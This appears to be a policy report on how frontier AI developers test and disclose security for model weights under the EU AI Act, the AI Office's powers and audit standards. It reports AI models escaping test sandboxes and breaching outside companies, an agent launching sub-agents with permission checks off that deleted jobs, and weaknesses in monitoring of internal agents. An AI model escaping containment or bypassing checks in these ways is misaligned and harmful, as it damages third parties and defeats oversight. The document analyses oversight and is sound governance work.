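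**The supplier breach.** On 10 July, a company that maintains the provider's login software warns that intruders have been in its network for weeks. Four days later, the provider discovers that someone used a stolen password to open Model B's parameter files. If the warning alone made it reasonable to suspect that someone had accessed the files, the first report is due by 15 July. Otherwise, it is due by 19 July. If the intruders had not reached the parameters, the provider could treat the breach as a near miss. It would not owe an incident report but might have to reassess its Framework and update the Model Report.

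After the first report, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Code treats an incident as resolved once the provider has taken corrective measures, which must repair the harm only "if possible". If a model is stolen, the incident could therefore count as resolved while the thief still has a copy.

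## What providers have published about their security testing

Everyone outside a provider, except the AI Office, has to rely on what the provider publishes to learn when it last tested its defences and what the testers found. Providers publish at most a summary of their Framework and Model Reports.

OpenAI and Google each put most of their public statements about security in one document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), is a public summary of its Framework under the Code. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out in April. Anthropic divides the subject among its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a Frontier Safety Roadmap of dated goals, and periodic Risk Reports. Anthropic (2026) last revised the roadmap on 19 October. The latest Risk Report is 186 pages long, and a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*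 (2026), examines what the report reveals about security.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers named | Criminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies | Not stated | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups |
| Penetration tests | Planned in 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Security red-teaming | Planned in 2024; a test of internal monitoring in 2026 | Yes | Possible at higher security levels |
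| Outside reviewer | METR, for internal monitoring | External assessors, unnamed | Not stated |
| Bounty covering infrastructure | Not stated | Yes | Not stated |
| Result | Several weaknesses in internal monitoring, some since fixed | Not stated | Not stated |
| Date of a test | February and March 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |

"Not stated" means the company's main passages on security do not cover the point. The company may still do the work or describe it elsewhere. For example, Google's framework mentions bug bounties only as a safeguard against misuse of its models, but Google has paid outsiders for finding flaws in its websites since 2010.

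The table leaves out Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI, so it supports no conclusion about their testing. xAI and Meta, which has not signed the Code, had both published safety frameworks by late 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025).

### Which attackers the companies plan for

Google comes closest to publishing a Security Goal. It recommends a security level for each dangerous capability, using the scale from RAND's report on protecting model weights. A model that could greatly help with biological weapons, cyberattacks or mass manipulation should have "Security Level 2+", which Google added to the scale. This level combines RAND's second level with measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, the two kinds of attacker that every goal under the Code must cover. Google recommends Level 3 for a model that has substantially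 accelerated AI progress and Level 4 for one that could fully automate the work of its AI research teams, but stresses that the whole industry would have to adopt Level 4.

Google follows RAND's goals and principles but not its list of concrete measures. It can also accept a lower security level than recommended if it judges the protection adequate, for instance because it matches the protection of similar models. If every company reasoned this way, each could use the others' poor security to justify its own.

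Google acknowledges that states might want to steal a model that is good at cyberattacks, but it recommends only Level 2+ for such a model, partly because automated defences could limit the harm after a theft. Google published this argument more than seven months before AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest test network in every run. The argument depends on defenders automating about as fast as attackers, and that assumption now looks less safe.

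Anthropic introduced its current protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), with Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, they are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states that can combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop attackers this capable.

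Until May 2025, the exclusion for insiders was narrower and explicitly covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" (Anthropic, 2026). The wider exclusion is hard to reconcile with the Code, which requires a Security Goal to cover insiders. But ASL-3 is part of Anthropic's voluntary policy. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for legal requirements, which also covers protecting model parameters, so Anthropic's Security Goal may be broader than ASL-3.

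In its roadmap, Anthropic aims to keep its models "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Most attackers are not very skilled, so a company could meet this aim and still be vulnerable to the few most likely to succeed. Anthropic also declines to promise any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

OpenAI says it aims to protect model weights, training data and customer data from "unauthorized access, disclosure, or compromise". It does not say who the attacker might be, which could be anyone from a student to a foreign intelligence service, so a reader cannot tell how strong an attack OpenAI expects to withstand.

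### Which tests they describe

Google DeepMind states that Google's security infrastructure undergoes penetration testing and other assessments, and that the company uses the results to improve it. Google DeepMind mentions red-teaming that imitates well-resourced attackers only among the measures that Level 2+ "may include". This is fairly good evidence that Google runs penetration tests, but it doesn't show that Google has ever simulated a theft of Gemini's parameters.

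Anthropic published a more detailed plan in October 2024. It intended to hire a range of outside red teams and penetration testers to simulate dishonest insiders and attacks through software suppliers, a route that Appendix 4.5 does not mention. It also planned to test its physical security and to plant fake parameter files that would reveal an intruder. Anthropic described the plan as non-binding, so it shows only what the company intended at the time.

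Anthropic has since published a red-teaming result on jailbreaks, though not on theft. In February 2026 the company set a goal called "World-class internal red-teaming", which it completed in October. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company built an automated system to find jailbreaks that get past its filters for biological weapons. It compared the system with participants in its bug bounties, using eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months.

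This is good evidence about how Anthropic tests its filters. Readers who see only the goal's name could easily mistake it for evidence about the company's network, because the roadmap also covers model theft.

### OpenAI's July 2026 account

On 31 July 2026, two days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, which describes how the company's practices fit the EU's rules. It covers testing before release, the system cards that accompany major models, and the company's two governance frameworks. It also mentions work with outside experts, government institutes in the US and UK, and the industry body Frontier Model Forum.

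The outside experts in OpenAI's Red Teaming Network test its models, but the account does not mention any test of the company's own infrastructure. Its main example of good governance is in cybersecurity, but concerns who may use OpenAI's models. OpenAI gives vetted defenders access to its most advanced cyber models, and since May 2026 it has worked with European cyber agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. This may well make Europe more secure, but it does not show whether a thief could copy those models from OpenAI.

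OpenAI refers readers to the Frontier Governance Framework for information about its own security. The July account is therefore best read as a guide to OpenAI's policies that offers no new evidence under Appendix 4.5.

### A close reading of OpenAI's assurance statement

OpenAI has published the most specific public statement about infrastructure testing, a two-sentence passage headed "Security assurance". It says OpenAI validates its security controls through internal and external assessments, and lists penetration tests, red-teaming, scans for known flaws, ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 Type II audits. OpenAI also says it has vulnerability disclosure programmes and round-the-clock incident response.

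Together with the rest of the document, the statement covers most of Appendix 4.5.

| Part of Appendix 4.5 | What OpenAI states | What a reader cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| External security reviews | "Independent assessments validate effectiveness" | Whether any reviewer tried to reach the parameters |
| Red-teaming | Listed | Who attacked what, for how long, and how far they got |
| Bug bounties | Not stated in this document | Which systems are in scope |
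| Personnel integrity testing | Not stated; staff screening, training and monitoring | Whether anyone tests these measures |
| Channel for outside reports | Vulnerability disclosure programmes | How quickly OpenAI fixes what people report |
| Detection tools | Continuous monitoring | Whether an alarm went off during a red-team exercise |
| Response team | Available at all hours | Whether it could stop a copy in time |

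The sentence is about security controls, so the red-teaming it mentions is presumably an attack on OpenAI's defences. OpenAI uses the document to meet a Californian law as well as the Code, so a false claim in it would carry legal risk.

As the gap in the bug bounty row shows, a document's omission of a security measure is weak evidence that the provider doesn't use it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) records that OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework mentions bug bounties and red-teaming across the company's corporate, research and product systems, which someone who read only the newer document would have missed.

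OpenAI's statement does not show how demanding the tests are. It could describe a secret three-month attempt by ten outsiders to copy a marker file, or a week's attack on the office network by two employees. The phrase "internal and external assessments" does not specify which tests outsiders carried out. The red team could be internal and the external work could consist of audits, which examine how a company manages security more than whether a particular attacker could steal a model.

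Controls described as "validated" may still have been breached in testing. If a red team reached the parameters and OpenAI then fixed the weakness it had used, the company could reasonably call its controls validated.

In the same document, OpenAI says it will not consider a six-month update of the Model Report necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. OpenAI does not mention changes in security, so weaker protection alone would probably not lead to a six-month update, though a serious incident could still prompt a separate one.

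### Published results and incidents

In February and March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has patched some of them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The exercise did not involve stealing parameters, but it is relevant to Appendix 4.5 because the Code treats a model that copies itself out as an insider threat, and this monitoring is one way to catch it. The public version of the report does not reveal how serious the remaining vulnerabilities are.

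The October roadmap update describes two further projects. Anthropic built prototypes of isolated environments to find out how much extreme security would slow its work, but did not focus on the corresponding physical protections. It also began signing its models' internal output so that it can check which parameters produced it. The signatures have exposed one harmless glitch. Both projects aim to build better controls, and neither shows whether an attacker could defeat the existing ones.

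Incidents are at least as informative as these tests. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, which they could reach for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any parameters. But it learned of the problem from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The incident is evidence that Anthropic responded quickly but was slow to detect the problem.

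Another incident exposed a gap in Anthropic's internal monitoring. An employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs had disappeared, and might have taken longer to notice a less visible action, such as copying a file.

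Anthropic has also had trouble keeping models inside their test environments. On 30 July it reported three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to a configuration mistake in an outside company's test environment. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* puts the number of times a model had unintended internet access at 141,006, and points out that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

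Anthropic has published far more about its failures than OpenAI or Google have, but this does not show that it is less secure. Ranking companies by the failures they disclose would favor those that disclose none.

### What has changed since 2025

In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published a mapping of company practices to the third draft of the Code. The researchers matched excerpts from the public documents of more than a dozen companies, such as safety frameworks and model cards, to each measure in the safety and security section. They found excerpts from at least five companies for most measures, but did not judge whether any company complied. The excerpts were useful to drafters who wanted to know whether a measure was realistic, because they showed that companies had already described the practice in public, though not how well anyone carried it out.

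The mapping also predates the final Code, so it assesses companies against the March 2025 version of the assurance clause, in which the listed measures were optional.

By November 2025, two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had written outside testing into their policies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Anthropic's ASL-3 standard required a way to audit the security programme and report the findings to management. It recommended methods such as checking a sample of controls and independent testing by renowned red-teamers. OpenAI's framework required regular third-party audits for models with "High" capability.

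All three companies have published new documents since then. OpenAI now describes its assessments as current practice, whereas the 2025 framework required them. Google added Level 2+ in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, calls this an improvement but says the framework still relies on internal judgement and has limited external accountability.

Anthropic changed the most, rewriting its policy in February 2026 and introducing the roadmaps and Risk Reports, which are the source of nearly all the results and incidents above. In April it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, the power to request an outside review of these reports. Mowshowitz notes that the trust had not used this power for the August report. Anthropic has promised to keep its protections at least as rigorous as they were in February 2026. In its roadmap, it lists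 red-teaming and bug bounties among these protections, but describes them as ways to assess the threat of jailbreaks.

Readers know more about which attackers two of the three companies have in mind and what has gone wrong at one of them, but there is still no published result of an attempt to steal a model's parameters from any of the three.

### Why providers withhold detail

Anthropic says it redacts its roadmap mainly to protect intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current defences. In a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it withheld commercial information when it judged the public benefit too small to justify publication. It planned to show the full text to an internal team and some outside reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

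Providers have a strong security reason to withhold a report that describes a weakness. Suppose a red team reaches the model's parameters in March through a badly configured login server, and the provider needs until June to replace the server. Publishing the report in April would show thieves how to get in. Even after June, the report would reveal how the provider has arranged its network.

Anthropic left specific weaknesses in its monitoring out of the public August report, partly to keep them out of training data. A future model trained on descriptions of those weaknesses could learn how to avoid being caught.

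However, redactions can make the remaining text hard to use. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls on its model parameters, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people for access, and hourly re-authentication for powerful accounts. Six of the ten have caveats, but Anthropic redacted the caveats and did not identify which six controls they apply to, so a reader cannot fully rely on any of the ten. Anthropic also redacted an entire appendix, including its title, from its February *Risk Report* (2026).

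The redactions in Anthropic's roadmap protect it mainly from outside attackers. They do little to keep its contents from a dishonest employee, because Anthropic shares the unredacted version with all full-time staff.

Security is a much weaker reason to withhold basic facts about a test. A thief would gain little from knowing that outsiders attacked a provider's research network for 12 weeks last spring, or that the provider has since fixed every serious weakness they found. The METR exercise shows that a company can publish such facts without explaining how to repeat the attack. Commercial and legal caution probably explains much of the remaining silence. A provider that admits its testers reached the model's parameters may lose customers and gives the AI Office a reason to ask questions.

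## What the AI Office receives and what it can check

A provider can withhold security details from the public, but it has much less freedom to withhold them from the AI Office. Under Measure 7.7 of the Code, signatories give the AI Office their Model Reports without redactions, except those required by national security laws. However, these reports contain the provider's own description of its security, and the AI Office will often have to ask for the test results behind it.

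### The security section of a Model Report

Measure 7.3(3) of the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires the Security Goal, all the security mitigations, an explanation of how they meet the goal, and a justification for any replacement of a listed measure.

None of the four is a test result. The report must say much more about a model's behaviour. It must include the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each, and the limitations of the safety mitigations. On security, a provider could write that testing had confirmed its controls, without explaining who attacked what or for how long.

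A provider that knew of an open route to the model's parameters could not honestly explain how its mitigations meet the goal. It could more easily leave out a route it had already closed, even though the AI Office would want to know how long the parameters had been exposed.

Under Measure 7.4, the Model Report must also include any available reports from independent external security reviews, as far as confidentiality obligations allow. These may be the only security evidence there that the provider did not write itself. But a provider with adequate in-house expertise does not need an outside review, so it may have no report to send. Even when a review exists, the provider negotiated the reviewer's contract and may have agreed to terms that stop it from sharing the report. The ban on redactions does not solve this, because leaving out a separate document is not a redaction.

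A signatory acting in good faith can also deliver the full report to the AI Office up to 15 business days after launch if it first sends an interim version. The interim version must explain why the model's risks are acceptable, but it does not need to include the security section.

| Evidence | Sent to the AI Office without a request? | Published? |
|---|---|---|
| Security Goal and list of mitigations | Yes | High-level description of the mitigations |
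| How the mitigations meet the goal | Yes | No explicit duty |
| Reasons for replacing a listed measure | Yes | No explicit duty |
| Outside security review | Yes, if available and not confidential | No duty |
| Full report of a red-team exercise by the provider's own staff | No explicit duty | No duty |
| Decision to do without an outside review | No explicit duty | No duty |
| Serious security breach | Yes, in an incident report | No duty |

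The last column follows from Measure 10.2, under which signatories publish summaries of their Framework and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their mitigations or reveal sensitive commercial information. Because the AI Office has the full version, it can check whether the summary is more reassuring than the original, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report.

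### What providers must keep on file

Measure 10.1 requires signatories to keep a file for at least ten years after a model's release and give it to the AI Office on request. The file covers the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations, but security mitigations are not on the list. The drafters may have wanted to avoid putting everything a thief would need in a single document, or may have thought the Model Report was enough.

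A more general clause partly fills the gap by requiring signatories to keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in their management of systemic risk, and of their reasons for relying on a particular best practice or state-of-the-art method. Protecting a model from theft is part of managing systemic risk, so the clause covers the choice of security mitigations and probably the decision to use internal testers. Whether it covers raw evidence, such as the testers' logs, is less clear. The ten-year period is attached to the first list, and providers can compile the other records when the AI Office asks for them.

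The Commission has five years to fine a provider for a breach, and its investigative steps can restart that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. If a provider deletes its red-team logs after two years, the Commission may no longer be able to find out how well the provider tested its model, even though it may still be able to impose a fine.

### The power to demand more

The AI Office can go beyond what providers submit under the Code. The Act sets out its main powers in *Article 91* on information requests, *Article 92* on evaluations, *Article 93* on corrective measures and *Article 101* on fines. These powers apply to all providers of general-purpose models, including those that have not signed the Code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations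 and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation that providers draw up under the Act and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It could therefore ask for the complete report of a red-team exercise, the testers' logs and the list of fixes. A private confidentiality agreement would be a weak reason to refuse, since the provider has a legal duty to answer. The provider remains responsible if its lawyers send an incomplete or misleading reply.

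The power to request information is probably the AI Office's most useful one for checking security, because it gives direct access to the evidence and takes little effort to use. But the AI Office has to know what to ask for. If it asks "Do you conduct red-teaming?", a provider can simply answer yes. It would do better to ask for every exercise in the past two years that targeted the model's parameters, including those in which the testers succeeded.

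Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board. It can do this to assess compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It can also appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

The rules on these experts are more concrete than the Code's definition of an independent reviewer. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with the provider, and whether the expert has had contracts with that provider or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. A past contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which is sensible because a strict ban could exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. The Commission must also check the expert's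 information security, and the provider can object to the choice of expert.

The third power, in Article 93, lets the Commission request that providers take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain their general duties and the rules on their representatives in the EU. Oddly, this power does not mention Article 55, which contains the security duty. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the power as covering a provider's obligations in general, which is broader than the article's wording.

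The Commission has other ways to act on poor security. It can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or take mitigation measures if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It can also make a provider's commitments binding if they address a systemic risk. But if the only problem is that a provider has never tested its defences properly, the Commission has no express power under Article 93 to order tests. It would first have to evaluate the model, obtain a voluntary commitment, or threaten a fine.

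A provider can be fined for infringing any of the relevant rules, including Article 55, and for failing to answer a request, provide access or carry out a requested measure. Article 101 sets the same maximum for all these cases, 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for withholding information or access. Christoph puts 3 percent of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

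The Commission must take account of commitments made under the Code when it sets the amount of a fine. Before it imposes the fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written response. In urgent cases, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence shows an infringement at first sight, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market.

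### Whether the AI Office can inspect networks and buildings

Article 92 provides for evaluations of "the general-purpose AI model", with access through programming interfaces, other technical means or source code. That wording fits testing a model with prompts better than testing whether someone can break into a server room.

The Implementing Regulation defines the power broadly. Access may include the model's parameters, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access the provider's employees have. An expert with an ordinary researcher's account could check whether the account opens files it should not, or whether copying a large file sets off an alarm. These checks would come close to the internal stage of a red-team exercise.

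Article 92 allows evaluations of compliance with obligations under the Act, including the obligation to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Evaluators cannot assess that protection just by querying the model. The Commission would therefore have a good reply if a provider objected that an implementing regulation cannot extend the Act, and that access to a model does not include access to the machines around it.

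Even the broad reading may not cover systems that don't host the model, such as employees' laptops and the office login system, where real attackers often start. The Implementing Regulation also gives the AI Office no right to enter premises, so it cannot send someone to test a data centre's physical security unless the provider agrees.

Other EU laws are more explicit:

| Law | Who can inspect | Right to enter premises |
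|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | AI Office and appointed experts | None stated |
| Competition law (Regulation 1/2003) | Commission | Yes; inspectors can copy records and seal rooms |
| Digital Services Act, for the largest platforms and search engines | Commission | Yes; inspectors can demand explanations of IT systems and algorithms |
| DORA, for critical technology suppliers to banks | European financial supervisors | Yes, including operation centres |
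| NIS 2 Directive, for essential services | National authorities | Yes, along with security audits and scans |

The most relevant contrast is the NIS 2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law, which gives authorities several ways to check security directly. This suggests that lawmakers knew how to write an inspection power but did not include one in the rules for systemic-risk AI models. NIS 2 also covers many cloud and data-centre companies, so a national authority may be able to enter a building in the EU where a provider's model runs. But it would be checking whether the cloud company meets its own duties, not whether the provider meets its Security Goal.

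Article 75 may give the AI Office an indirect way to inspect a provider's premises. As originally adopted, it gives the Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over an AI system if the same company developed both the system and its underlying model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Under the EU's product rules, such authorities can enter business premises. However, the Office would have to be checking the *system's* compliance, and a provider could challenge an inspection of ChatGPT that was really about the theft of model parameters.

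The location of a provider's facilities limits all these powers. A provider based in the United States may keep its most valuable parameters there, and EU officials cannot enter an American data centre at will. For physical security, the AI Office will mostly have to rely on documents such as visitor logs, supplier contracts and reports from testers who have been inside.

The access rules create security problems. They increase the number of people who can read the parameters, and they let the Commission require a provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators do, though only as far as necessary. Switching off the logging stops the provider from watching the test and adjusting to it, but could also hide an intruder using an evaluator's stolen password. The evaluators and the provider would be wise to agree on an independent record that neither can alter.

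### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office first used its new powers three weeks after receiving them, when it asked AI developers to detail their security practices. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, dates the requests to 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published two days later, quotes the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, as saying that the Commission had sent them that week.

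Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She confirmed that they included some developers of the most advanced models but not all providers, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether they had received one.

The questions on security addressed the central requirement of Article 55(1)(d). Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know whether providers had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models, and how they prevented humans or AI from stealing them. The Commission also asked how much access outside evaluators get, how companies handle security recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of released models. In October, Virkkunen added that the questions covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin,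 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

The accounts differ somewhat on which companies received which requests. Mätzler describes a general request with extra Article 55 questions for some providers, while Euractiv describes security requests to a few leading developers and separate copyright requests to more than 30 companies. Both accounts probably describe the same round of letters, in which only the smaller group received security questions.

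Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". The companies still had to answer. If a company does not, the Commission can send a further request and then impose a fine, according to Euractiv.

A second set of requests concerned specific incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about models that broke into outside organisations during tests, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Constantin. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates these requests to October. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any EU-based organisations.

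In the latest news, from early December, Stanciuc relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations into both companies, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore not publicly found either company in breach, and the answers to the August questions about model theft remain confidential.

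### What the summer's incidents show about containment

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported its three cases of unauthorised access later that month. On 18 September, Google reported a similar case, in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that the model had guessed login details, which it treated as within the scope of the test.

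Models at three leading developers got past the limits of their test environments. This is strong evidence that a developer can have a sandbox without knowing whether it works, and it makes the lack of a dedicated sandbox test in Appendix 4.5 look more serious.

The incidents do not show that any model copied its own parameters. An AI agent typically runs commands on one machine while its parameters sit on other, better protected servers, so reaching the internet from the first machine does not give the agent access to its parameters. The incidents also occurred during tests of hacking ability, in which developers give models tools and goals that would make an escape more likely than in an ordinary customer's session.

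The failures are still strong evidence against any general claim of containment. A provider that wants to make such a claim should have someone attack the sandbox from the inside before putting a model there, and check that every outgoing connection is blocked or recorded. It should do the same for environments that contractors run, since a mistake in an outside company's environment caused the incidents at Anthropic, and a written assurance from that company would not have revealed it.

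### Whether the Act covers models under test

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). He added that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

Lawyers doubt that the Act applies to these incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity on AI models before their release. The incidents took place during testing, so on a plain reading they are excluded if the models were unreleased. Testing in real-world conditions is an exception to the exclusion, but this seems to cover companies that deliberately try out a system on the public, not tests that accidentally escape into the real world.

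People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, Stanciuc reports. The Act's recital on cybersecurity gives this reading some support because it refers to a model's entire lifecycle. Protection that began only at launch would also come too late for parameters stolen months earlier. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach under the Act, Euractiv reported, although a company may report an incident as a precaution without accepting that it had to.

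The outcome probably depends on whether each model involved was already on the market. If it was, the exclusion for activity before release did not cover it, and the provider's duties applied in full. If it was unreleased, the lawyers have the better argument on the wording, because a recital cannot override an article. The companies might also argue that the Commission cannot fine them for events in July, since its power to fine began on 2 August.

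Signatories to the Code have promised to protect models in development, but the Code is voluntary, and the AI Office can fine companies only for breaking the law. If the exclusion covers everything that happens before release, the AI Office may have no power to demand evidence about the security of the sandboxes and servers that hold the most capable models. A provider that kept its best model for internal use might never have to supply this evidence.

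### Staff and sources of information

The AI Office also needs people who can tell a good security test from a poor one. Christoph wrote in May that the unit for systemic-risk models was small and that even fewer independent experts were qualified to evaluate frontier models. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain recommending at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted criticism within the EU of the pace of enforcement and the resources given to it.

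The AI Office needs the right mix of skills as well as enough staff. A team of machine-learning researchers might read a red-team report and not notice that the testers never got beyond the office network. The AI Office could hire penetration testers or appoint them as experts. The Commission may keep a standing list of experts and choose from it without a new selection procedure, which would help if an incident required a quick response.

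The AI Office already has some help. Mätzler reports that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation. The scientific panel can ask the Commission to request information from a provider, and it met in person for the first time on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model. Downstream providers will rarely know how a model's parameters are protected, so their reports are more likely to concern outages or strange behaviour. Whistleblowers could be far more valuable for security. For example, an engineer may know that a red team copied the marker file in March and that the Model Report in June described the same controls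 as effective. If the engineer reported this, the AI Office could request the relevant document by title and date.

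## Certificates and audit standards that exist or are proposed

A certificate could confirm that a qualified assessor had checked a provider's security against a common standard, so the AI Office would not have to judge every provider's red-team reports by itself. No such certificate exists for developers of systemic-risk models. Some developers hold certificates and audit reports on related matters, and several groups are working on standards closer to what such a certificate would need.

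### What a certification scheme consists of

The EU has one working cybersecurity certification scheme, which covers products such as chips and follows an international standard called Common Criteria. Suppose a manufacturer claims that a thief cannot extract the secret key from a stolen bank card's chip. The *published criteria* describe the threats that this type of chip must resist. The *accredited assessors*, laboratories whose competence an official body has checked, attack the chip using a set *test method* and score each attack by the time, skill, equipment and inside knowledge it takes. A certification body reads the laboratory's report and makes the *decision* on whether to certify the chip. It then carries out *surveillance*, and a serious new weakness that the manufacturer leaves unfixed leads to *withdrawal* of the certificate.

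Laboratories sort attackers into bands by score, so a buyer can see how strong an attacker each chip resisted and compare the certificates.

| Part of a scheme | Bank card chip | Developer of a systemic-risk model |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Shared requirements for this type of chip | Partial: Appendix 4 lists common measures, but each provider sets its own Security Goal |
| Test method | Scored attacks in a laboratory | None |
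| Accredited assessors | Approved laboratories | None for this purpose |
| Decision | A certification body passes or fails the chip | None: the AI Office can find a breach but does not certify that a provider is secure |
| Surveillance | Checks while the certificate lasts | Partial: updates to the Framework and Model Report |
| Withdrawal | The certification body cancels the certificate | No certificate to cancel, though the Commission can restrict a model |

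The most serious gap is the lack of a defined test method, because nobody can accredit assessors without one. Banks receive an attestation after threat-led testing, which follows a defined method, but even that attestation has no pass mark.

A scheme for AI developers would also be harder to run than one for chips. A laboratory can attack a few sample chips until they break and apply the result to millions of identical ones. A provider is a single organisation whose staff, software and buildings constantly change, so its certificate would go out of date faster and need much more surveillance.

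### What existing certificates show about theft

An existing certificate is useful to the extent that it supports a specific claim, such as "ten professionals with €1 million cannot copy our model's parameters".

| Instrument | What the assessor examines | Who sets the scope | Does the assessor attack the system? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How an organisation manages information security | The organisation | No | Whether a particular attacker would fail |
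| SOC 2 Type II | Whether stated controls worked over a period | The organisation | No | Controls that the organisation did not include |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | The organisation | No | Most defences against theft |
| ETSI baseline for AI security | Security practices over an AI system's life | Usually the developer | Not necessarily; the developer must test before release | Any named attacker |
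| EU Common Criteria scheme | A product, such as a chip | The manufacturer, often using a shared profile | Yes, in most cases | Everything around the product |

**ISO/IEC 27001** is the best-known standard for managing information security. The organisation decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks to them and chooses controls. It also writes a statement explaining which of the standard's reference controls it uses and why it leaves out the others. An outside auditor reads documents, interviews staff and checks samples, such as the records of ten recent access reviews. A certificate normally lasts three years, with surveillance audits at least once a year.

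A provider could certify the division that sells its chatbot to businesses and leave out the clusters where it trains new models. The certificate would be valid but would provide no evidence about the security of unreleased parameters. Including the clusters would help, but the provider would still decide which risks to accept. A provider that had prepared only for amateur attackers could therefore hold the same certificate as one that had prepared for a foreign intelligence service.

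The certificate still has value, because much of Appendix 4 consists of routines such as software updates, background checks and access reviews. The AI-assisted attackers that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen since September exploited only familiar weaknesses, which such routines should remove. An auditor who finds that staff skipped half of last year's access reviews has found a weakness that a thief could exploit. Anyone relying on the certificate should ask for its scope and the statement of controls, because the certificate alone contains very little information.

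**SOC 2 Type II** is an audit report rather than a certificate. The organisation describes its system and controls, and an accounting firm tests whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The firm assesses the controls against criteria published by the American accountancy profession. The audit always covers security, and the organisation can add other topics, such as confidentiality.

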